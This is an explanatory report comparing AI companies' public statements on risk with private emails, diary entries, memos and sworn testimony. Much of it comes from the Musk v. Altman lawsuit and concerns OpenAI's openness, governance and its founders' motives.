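# Private and public views of AI risk: what lawsuits, leaks and departures show about AI companies

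## What the companies said in public, and what would count as a gap

Since 2023, court filings, leaked papers, resignations and open letters have revealed some of what people inside artificial intelligence (AI) companies wrote and said privately about the dangers of their work. Most of this material concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the rest concerns its rivals. The companies also discussed danger publicly, with lawmakers, on their websites and, more recently, with investors. This section describes those public statements first, so that readers can judge whether insiders told one another something different.

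### OpenAI, its rivals and the people involved

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and named donors who had together committed $1 billion. Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments firm Stripe, took the same post at the lab.

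In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. So it set up a company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the limit went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Everyone who invested or took a job signed papers accepting that the mission came before their money. In November 2023 this arrangement let a handful of directors, whose duty was to a charity, dismiss Altman as chief executive of one of the most valuable start-ups in the world,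 though he returned within days.

Altman later tried to separate the business from the nonprofit, and a revised plan in May 2025 left him "only partway toward his goal", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement in force since 28 October 2025. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation sits above a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation owns 26% of the corporation, slightly less than Microsoft does, but it alone can appoint and replace the corporation's directors. Nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the corporation's board.

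Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023 and its interim chief executive for the first days after Altman's dismissal. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in February 2018, started the rival firm xAI in 2023 and sued his former partners in 2024. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until he left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with several colleagues in 2021. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, an older lab owned by Google. Far fewer internal papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are public, because no founder of either has fought a trial like Musk's against the company. The thin record at those two firms is therefore weak evidence that people there spoke more candidly than people at OpenAI.

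The main dates are these:

- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI.
- **2018:** Musk leaves the board; OpenAI publishes its charter.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates its capped-profit company.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
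- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns days later.
- **2024:** OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people; its exit agreements, which tied equity to silence, become public; current and former employees publish the "Right to Warn" letter; Musk files his federal suit.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring.
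- **April and May 2026:** *Musk v. Altman* goes to trial in Oakland, and the court dismisses Musk's claims because he sued too late.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI files confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a time when, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, its valuation stood at $852 billion.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls on the whole industry to slow down.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange after a sale of shares that, as Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported, raised $81.3 billion. A Texas judge sets 15 March 2027 for the trial of a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

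### What they said about risk

When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in 2015, they wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could damage it. In 2019, in the same post that explained the new company to investors, they listed three dangers: machines pursuing wrongly specified goals, malicious people subverting systems already in use, and an economy growing out of control without improving human lives.

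The fullest early statement is OpenAI's charter, published in 2018 and still on its website in June 2026. It is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (Others use the term for a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) OpenAI says in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary. The company also commits itself to the research needed to make AGI safe.

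In the most unusual clause, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the terms to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise is hard to hold OpenAI to, because the company itself would decide which rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI.

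OpenAI's public statements also became less committed to openness. In 2015 its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish. Fortune (2026) went through the company's yearly filings and found that the mission statement for 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In its later charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce that in future.

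On 30 May 2023 the wider industry took a position by signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever all signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The statement is very clear evidence of what these people were willing to say in public. Two months earlier Musk and more than 1,000 others had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, but the May statement set no specific goal beyond discussion, as Bove (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. It also gave no probability or date and committed the signatories to no particular action.

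They have since changed how they talk about the risks in public, but they have not started denying them. In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* of "preventing catastrophic harm" and said he expected periods in which AI developers would have to solve serious safety problems with governments before going further. He did not repeat the charter's promise to help a safer rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That reading goes slightly beyond the texts, because the charter stayed online and Altman did not withdraw it, but someone who read only the newer document would not know about the promise.

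Anthropic has been blunter, warning investors in the papers for its share sale that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks of various kinds. Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose what might hurt the investment, and their lawyers have good reason to list too many risks, so the passage is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is. It does show that they told investors a catastrophe was possible.

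In the tobacco cases, internal papers showed companies acknowledging a danger that they denied in public. An email in which an OpenAI executive worries that AI might kill everyone would not reveal that kind of gap, because the company's chief executive had signed a public statement of the same worry in May 2023. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, any gap usually has to be found in other areas. Meta is the exception among the large developers. Its leaders did not sign, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had "rubbished" the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, as Time reported. A private memo in which Meta's leaders expressed fear of human extinction from AI would therefore reveal a gap.

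### Four kinds of gap

A gap over danger is a difference between what leaders said in public and in private about how large or how near the threat is. At the three companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement, the gap would have to be one of degree, such as a private estimate of the risk far above what the same person told lawmakers, or a much earlier date for the threat. The gap could also run the other way. Bove reported that some critics suspected executives of talking about extinction to draw attention from harms already happening, such as the spread of false news. If the critics were right, the private papers should show that leaders worried less than they claimed.

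More of the evidence is about whether the company tests its models, staffs its safety teams and follows its own safety procedures as well as it tells outsiders. Public statements on this vary in how much they commit the company to. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". That is an opinion about what ought to happen, so a release without an audit would embarrass the company but would not make the statement false. Amodei went further on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An internal memo about a rushed launch would conflict sharply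 with that promise.

A gap over trust concerns the company's leaders and the bodies meant to check them. OpenAI's case to the public rested heavily on its structure. In 2019 its founders said they were committed to the mission "legally and personally" and offered the nonprofit's control as the guarantee. Evidence that a director privately wrote that the chief executive was misleading the board, or that a founder planned a structure quite unlike the one donors had heard about, would undercut that guarantee even if every safety test had gone perfectly. Outsiders depend most on the company's word about governance, because they cannot see when information is being kept from the board.

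The last gap is between a company's professed openness to criticism and what its contracts and managers let insiders say. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". Current and former employees are best placed to supply it, but a contract term that punishes them for criticism keeps them quiet. This gap also distorts the evidence for the other three. If employees stand to lose money by complaining, their silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

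### The test

Establishing any of these gaps requires a private statement and a public one on the same subject, made at about the same time. Each requirement rules out something that could be mistaken for a revelation.

Private statements should be compared with public ones from the same period, so that a change of mind isn't mistaken for a gap. In 2019 OpenAI said publicly that it was holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. In 2026 Altman called that "a misplaced worry". An anxious private email about GPT-2 from 2019 would conflict with his remark but match what the company was saying at the time, so it would show only that the company's view had changed in public. The same applies to openness. If a founder had written privately in 2016 that the lab should stop sharing its research, that would have contradicted its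 public position that year, but the same email in 2019 would have repeated the charter.

Companies also edit their public texts, so private remarks are best compared with the wording published at the time, where a copy survives. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding press release on the day it came out, and in that copy the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today leaves out "safely". A private remark from 2015 about keeping dangerous systems out of the wrong hands fits the original wording well, but the current wording much less well.

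People most often stretch the requirement that the public and private statements be about "the same matter". OpenAI's charter commits it to safety research in general terms, so a complaint that one team had too few computers does not contradict the charter, though it might well contradict a specific public promise about that team's share of computers. The vaguer a public statement is, the harder it is for a private one to contradict it.

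It also matters whose private view it is. OpenAI had about 100 employees in 2019 and has thousands now, so some will always think the company reckless and others will think it timid. If a researcher tells a colleague that management underrates a danger, and management keeps publishing its own assessment, management may be badly wrong but has not misled anyone about what it believes. The more serious charge is that the people who wrote or approved a public statement privately believed something else. That charge requires their own words, or at least proof that they had seen the researcher's argument and accepted it.

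The distinction matters less on plain questions of fact. If a company says a model went through a particular review and it did not, a junior employee's email can be enough to show that the statement was false. The only remaining question is whether the leaders knew.

Evidence of private views also varies in strength. A message written at the time is the best evidence, because its author was not yet arguing a case in public. Testimony given in 2026 about what somebody thought in 2023 relies on memory, although an oath and cross-examination make it somewhat more reliable. A statement after a resignation is made publicly, and the person making it may have a grievance, a new employer or, like Musk, a competing company. It may still be true, but it needs more support from documents than a message written at the time.

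The clearest comparisons are between public and private statements by the same person. Both the 2015 announcement and the 2019 account of the new company carry the bylines of Brockman and Sutskever. Where their private papers from those years have surfaced, readers have to guess much less about whose beliefs the public text was supposed to express.

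## Founders' emails and diary entries released in Musk v. Altman

The public knows what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another mainly because one of them, Musk, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He alleged that his former partners had used his gifts to a charity to build a business. In discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must give the other relevant documents, Musk's lawyers obtained years of emails and text messages, as well as Brockman's private diary.

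### How the papers came out

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages of Brockman's diary and had questioned him about particular passages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reported that filings unsealed that month also contained Brockman's deposition (sworn testimony given outside the courtroom) about the diary.

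OpenAI responded by publishing extracts too. On 16 January, in *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from the diary and gave an example of selective quotation. Musk's filing claimed that in 2017 he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". That was misleading, because the longer extract OpenAI published shows Musk talking about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or "C-corp", meaning a benefit corporation or an ordinary company. But OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish, and it is not neutral. On a page collecting documents about the dispute, it attributes Musk's behaviour to jealousy and regret at having walked away.

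The largest release came with the trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes more than 80 exhibits that became public between 29 April and 1 May, each with its court number. Testimony continued for another two weeks, so the list is incomplete.

Lawyers on both sides chose these documents to argue about a promise to a donor. They had no reason to look for the founders' honest opinion of how dangerous AI is, so a subject's absence from the exhibits means very little. The selection does not favour one side throughout. Exhibit 761, an exchange of texts from February 2018, reflects badly on Musk. Shivon Zilis, an aide of his who later joined OpenAI's board, asked whether she should stay friendly with OpenAI to "keep info flowing". He told her to, and added that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

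### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that he had given OpenAI money on two conditions, that it be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. If so, his gifts might have created a charitable trust, which the founders would have breached by building a business. OpenAI called the suit baseless.

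In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that she found the early emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves, and called whether a trust existed a "toss-up". In January 2026 she wrote that the evidence was still unclear and sent the claim to trial. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported that all the parties then agreed to an advisory jury, which left the decision to her.

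After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed, saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed with the others. Because the jurors found the claims too late, they were instructed to skip the questions about whether anyone had broken a trust or unjustly enriched himself, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its founding mission.

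The exhibits suggest why the deadline for suing was a serious problem for Musk. He sued in 2024, so what he knew before 2021 mattered a great deal. Altman had emailed him the terms for a profit-making partnership in August 2018 (Exhibit 236) and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019 (Exhibit 239). In September 2020 Musk posted publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. He did not complain to Altman of a "bait and switch" until October 2022 (Exhibit 296), a date that better supports his case.

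Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Other parts of the case are still open, including antitrust claims by Musk and his company xAI and counterclaims by OpenAI, so the May ruling is not yet a final judgment, which a losing party normally needs before it can appeal. On 19 May Musk's lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By 10 August she had not done so and they had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary. On 1 July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, for every claim without a final judgment, as MLex (2026) reported. A settlement could therefore end the case before any court considers OpenAI's mission.

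### The safeguards Altman proposed in 2015

On 24 June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for an AI lab (Exhibit 5). He wanted it to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the technology. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own whatever the lab built and use it for the good of the world, and a group of five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. For the group he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, which he then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all."

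In October Altman asked Musk to commit $100 million to start and perhaps add $30 million over five years (Exhibit 7). In the same exchange he proposed a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members, and up to three more would join within a year. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

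By November Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule (Exhibit 25). According to The Verge's summary, Musk objected only to other parts of the plan. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought that giving people Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives.

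In another email that month (Exhibit 12), Musk explained why he was taking part. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the "biggest near-term existential threat", "then action should follow belief", even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla.

OpenAI adopted some of this. Its incorporation papers (Exhibit 16) made it a nonprofit and ruled out private gain for any person, and its 2016 tax return (Exhibit 51) listed building a safety team among the year's accomplishments. The exact wording of the incorporation papers is uncertain. The Verge quotes a purpose clause about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, while PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes the phrase "charitable and/or educational purposes", so one of the two may be quoting an amended version.

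None of the exhibits on The Verge's list shows that the Safety Board ever met or that the rule about board consent ever entered the bylaws. The list does not include the bylaws, so this is only an absence of evidence. OpenAI later set up an internal deployment safety board to review models before release, but that is quite different from two founders each holding a key. OpenAI's public launch post mentioned neither a safety board nor a consent rule. Altman had offered both to a prospective donor, and only that donor could have complained if neither was put in place.

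OpenAI dropped the idea of keeping researchers' wealth separate from their work. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever circulated a table that gave each early employee a stake in a new company (Exhibit 153), and from 2019 employees could earn a limited return from OpenAI itself. Altman held to the original idea longer than most. He told Musk in August 2018 that he did not plan to take equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted", and in October 2022 he wrote that he had never had any. He allowed one exception, saying that if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity then".

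### Openness in public and in private

Readers can check OpenAI's commitment to open research more closely than anything else in these papers, because Sutskever's name is on both a public text and a private one about it, written about a month apart.

In the public launch post of 11 December 2015 (Exhibit 17), the founders encouraged publication and said they wanted to spread AI as widely "as is possible safely". They presented this as a benefit to humanity from a lab that had no need to make money.

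In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk to complain that Musk, Altman and others were praising open-source AI as though it would solve the problem (Exhibit 516). He called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Altman. Sutskever replied that as the lab got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

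Sutskever's email is consistent with the wording of the launch post. The founders had encouraged publication without promising that it would last, and the word "safely" left them room to stop. But someone who read the post in December would have taken openness for a principle, whereas Sutskever described it a few weeks later as a temporary policy that helped with hiring. While drafting the announcement with Altman, Musk had also written that its "whole point" was to attract top talent (Exhibit 14). Researchers deciding whether to leave a better-paid job were the readers most likely to rely on the lab staying open, and the founders did not tell them that it probably would not stay open.

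The gap between OpenAI's private and public views on openness widened afterwards. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, and its co-chair agreed at the start of 2016 that the company would share less, but its yearly filings for 2016 and 2017 still professed openness. OpenAI did not tell the public that it expected to publish less until its charter of April 2018, a little over two years later. The evidence for this gap is fairly firm, though it rests on one short exchange, and Sutskever may have had other reasons for openness that he left out of a quick reply to colleagues.

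OpenAI's charter cited safety and security as reasons to publish less research, but the company may also have had a commercial reason. Three months before the charter, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending (Exhibit 749). He added that its open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk endorsed the note and forwarded it to Brockman and Sutskever, so the people running OpenAI had the commercial argument before they published the charter. The exhibits do not show whether it persuaded them.

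Hassabis had his own interests, since Google would have benefited if a rival stopped promoting openness, whether or not openness was dangerous. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would convince the public that closed-source AI was wrong (Exhibit 532). Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no objection to proprietary work and might earn revenue itself one day.

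The exchange is also awkward for Musk. He told the court that open source was one of the two conditions of his donations, but within weeks of the launch he had agreed in writing that the lab should become less open.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money, and they were negotiating over a company. Musk wanted to run it, at least at first. The ownership table that Brockman and Sutskever proposed gave him 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. He also wanted to appoint four directors, rather than the three Sutskever had offered, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected that to change quickly as the board grew (Exhibit 686). In August Zilis reported to him that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, a binding agreement that no single person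 would have absolute control of AGI (Exhibit 152). They were willing to let him control the company for two or three years.

On 20 September they told Musk their fears directly (Exhibit 158). They wrote that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had shown them during the negotiation that control mattered greatly to him. They also rejected his argument that they could protect themselves by leaving, because they thought that once a company was really on the way to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

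In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk replied that he had had enough (Exhibit 157). He said they could either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

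OpenAI disclosed none of this in its charter seven months later or in March 2019, when it announced its new company and said only that Musk had left the board and had no formal role in the new company. A donor or recruit who read those texts would not have learned that two founders had feared a third might become a dictator and had doubted the motives of the fourth. This gap between private and public views concerned trust, and it was large because OpenAI was asking outsiders to rely on its structure and on the people running it.

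It is harder to say how much of the email was conviction and how much was bargaining. Brockman and Sutskever stood to gain if Musk took less control, and a warning about dictatorship is a more respectable argument than a demand for a larger share. But in the same message they offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable" if he would work with them. People who only wanted a better deal for themselves would probably not have offered that. Both motives seem to have been present, and Brockman's diary is good evidence of self-interest.

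The founders and their associates repeatedly wrote of their fear that Hassabis would reach AGI first, and Musk wrote in December 2018 that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands (Exhibit 853). Hassabis had no chance to answer in these exchanges, and the only message from him on The Verge's list is his warning about open-sourcing.

### Brockman's diary and the nonprofit promise

In court Musk said that Altman "stole a charity" by creating a profit-making company that became "the main thing" at OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating one, and his own messages offer considerable support for this. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" (Exhibit 559). In September 2017 he texted Zilis and others that they should get going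 on the OpenAI benefit corporation, as he had promised Brockman and Sutskever (Exhibit 691). His claims about his donations also need checking. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million, but the judge put the sum at a little over $44 million and the Associated Press at $38 million.

Musk's better argument concerns what happened after his September 2017 ultimatum. Two months later, according to PC Gamer, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that Musk was in the way. He added that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they had a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, and wrote that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of not having been honest about their plan, which was to go on seeking a for-profit company that left him out.

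Musk treats the diary's passage about the lie as a confession. But Brockman may have been working out what he could not honestly say, and the words "don't wanna say that we're committed" fit that reading. In September, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was "great with keeping the non-profit", and that Brockman and Sutskever were open to it but would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else (Exhibit 159). In December, PC Gamer reports, the founders raised the benefit corporation with Musk, though much less forcefully than Brockman had put it to himself. OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, 16 months after the entry, and Altman had sent Musk the terms beforehand. It is therefore hard to identify a flat lie, but much easier to believe that for some months Musk heard a softer version of what two of his partners wanted, because Brockman wrote that Musk would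 "correctly" complain of it.

In one of the most damaging entries, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit. He testified at the trial that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board, and that he and Sutskever decided against it because it seemed right for the mission but wrong personally. Lopatto (2026), reporting live from the court, connected the entry with that discussion. On this reading, Brockman was describing a wrong that he considered but did not commit.

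The explanation is plausible for that entry, which also mentions Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". It is less convincing for the entry about commitment, which was about what they could truthfully tell Musk. The two subjects also overlap, because Brockman had written in November that Musk was blocking the benefit corporation, and taking him off the board would have cleared the way for it. Swift reports another entry in which Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to cut Musk out of the plans for a for-profit company.

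Money also comes up in a note from August 2017, which contains the question "What will take me to $1B?" and calls the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". PC Gamer describes the note as unattributed but apparently Brockman's, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* attributes it to him. Brockman put his name to the 2015 launch post, in which OpenAI described itself as unconstrained by the need for financial return, and to the 2019 pledge of personal commitment to the mission. A person can want a billion dollars and still care about a mission, but readers of those texts had no way of knowing that he was thinking about both. Brockman had to read entries aloud on the stand, which he called "very painful", though he said he was not ashamed of any of them, as Belanger reported in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies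 in Musk lawsuit*.

Brockman's diary has a great advantage over the emails in that he wasn't trying to persuade anybody. The published passages barely mention the danger of AI, but Musk's lawyers were searching hundreds of pages for evidence of greed and bad faith, so the passages don't show how often Brockman worried about safety.

### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspected that the 2023 extinction statement was advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The founders' emails and diary entries offer a partial test of this.

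In November 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out, Musk wrote to Altman about an existential threat and Altman proposed limits on dangerous releases. OpenAI had no product to advertise then, and its 2016 income of around $13 million came mostly from gifts. These dates count against the simplest version of the view that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. Some of the gloomiest remarks were also made privately within the group. In February 2018 Zilis texted Musk that there was a "very low probability of a good future" unless somebody slowed Hassabis down.

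But several of these private emails were also sales pitches. Every remark Altman makes about danger in the 2015 exhibits is addressed to Musk, whose money and name he wanted. Altman proposed the Safety Board in the same exchange in which he asked for $100 million. Musk thought AI might be an existential threat, so the proposal was likely to appeal to him. Musk used the subject himself in April 2016, when he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer (Exhibit 70). He described OpenAI as a nonprofit developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised him one of the first.

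The better evidence of sincerity therefore comes from messages in which talk of danger could harm the writer's interests. Brockman and Sutskever's warning to Musk is the best candidate, since he answered it by threatening to end his funding. They risked less than it appears, however, because Musk had already told Jared Birchall, who managed his money, to hold back his usual quarterly gift of $5 million in August (Exhibit 662). Sutskever's reply about openness is useful because he was writing to people who already agreed with him, and he accepted that the lab would have to become more closed as it approached its goal, although openness was helping it to hire.

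The 2018 terms for investors are more ambiguous. OpenAI warned at the top that investors might lose everything, that they should think of the money "in the spirit of a donation", and that nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. A company that wanted only cash might have left out these warnings, but the last one could also have attracted investors who believed it. Birchall told Zilis that the arrangement looked like a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and was hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause (Exhibit 828).

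The founders did not invent their fear of AI to market ChatGPT, but they did use it to raise money and attract staff. Critics also suspect that leaders talk about extinction to divert attention from present harms. The early documents offer little evidence on this, because OpenAI did not yet have a mass product that could be harming anyone.

The emails and diary entries also show little about how worried the founders were about extinction. The danger the founders discussed most was that the wrong person or company would control AGI, which is a different fear from the one in the 2023 statement. None of the exchanges The Verge describes includes an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Musk did give a probability in December 2018, but it was for OpenAI being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, which he put at 0%.

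These exhibits contain no private message from the months around the 2023 statement in which Altman, whose signature attracted the most suspicion, discusses extinction. The closest is a text exchange with Musk in February 2023, reported by Fortune (2026). Altman called Musk his hero and said that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk, who founded xAI that year, was the one who raised the danger, apologising for the hurt but adding that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

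## Memos and sworn testimony about safety reviews before November 2023

Almost none of the founders' emails concern the safety of a particular product, because OpenAI had few products when they wrote them. By the end of 2022 it had ChatGPT and a deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Four former directors and two former employees have since testified under oath about those years, and some of them said that Altman had misreported what the board had approved or whether its review was required. Whether a review took place is a question of fact, so these accusations are easier to check than a founder's sincerity.

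### How Sutskever compiled and sent his memos

In autumn 2023 Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its nonprofit board. He was talking privately about Altman with the three directors who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, extracts of which appear in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that one of the three, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He put together a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had been "pretty careful" about what he included and that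 he thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman.

Both precautions failed: lawyers kept copies, and Musk's side and OpenAI's both questioned Sutskever about the Altman memo page by page. On 11 May 2026 he confirmed its main accusations to the jury, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Brockman memo has had much less scrutiny. At the end of the deposition, Molo complained that he had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that Musk's team had never asked for it.

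Accounts of the memos' length differ. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the Altman memo was 52 pages long. Journalists who read the memos for a magazine investigation published in April 2026 described about seventy pages of workplace messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. The larger figure most likely covers both memos, which would make the one on Brockman about 18 pages long. The journalists may also have counted attachments differently, but nothing in the two descriptions suggests that they saw a different version of the Altman memo.

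Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. He said he collected the screenshots when the outside directors asked for them. By either account, he had already decided that Altman should go when he wrote the memo, and he chose examples to persuade three people with the power to dismiss Altman.

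### What he had seen for himself

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, made this her main challenge, taking Sutskever through the memo and asking where each claim had come from.

Sutskever had written, for example, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. (Altman has consistently denied that Y Combinator fired him.) The memo's claim about how Brockman had left Stripe also came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked it with Brockman. Nor had he spoken to several people whom the memo named as witnesses. When Eddy asked why, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

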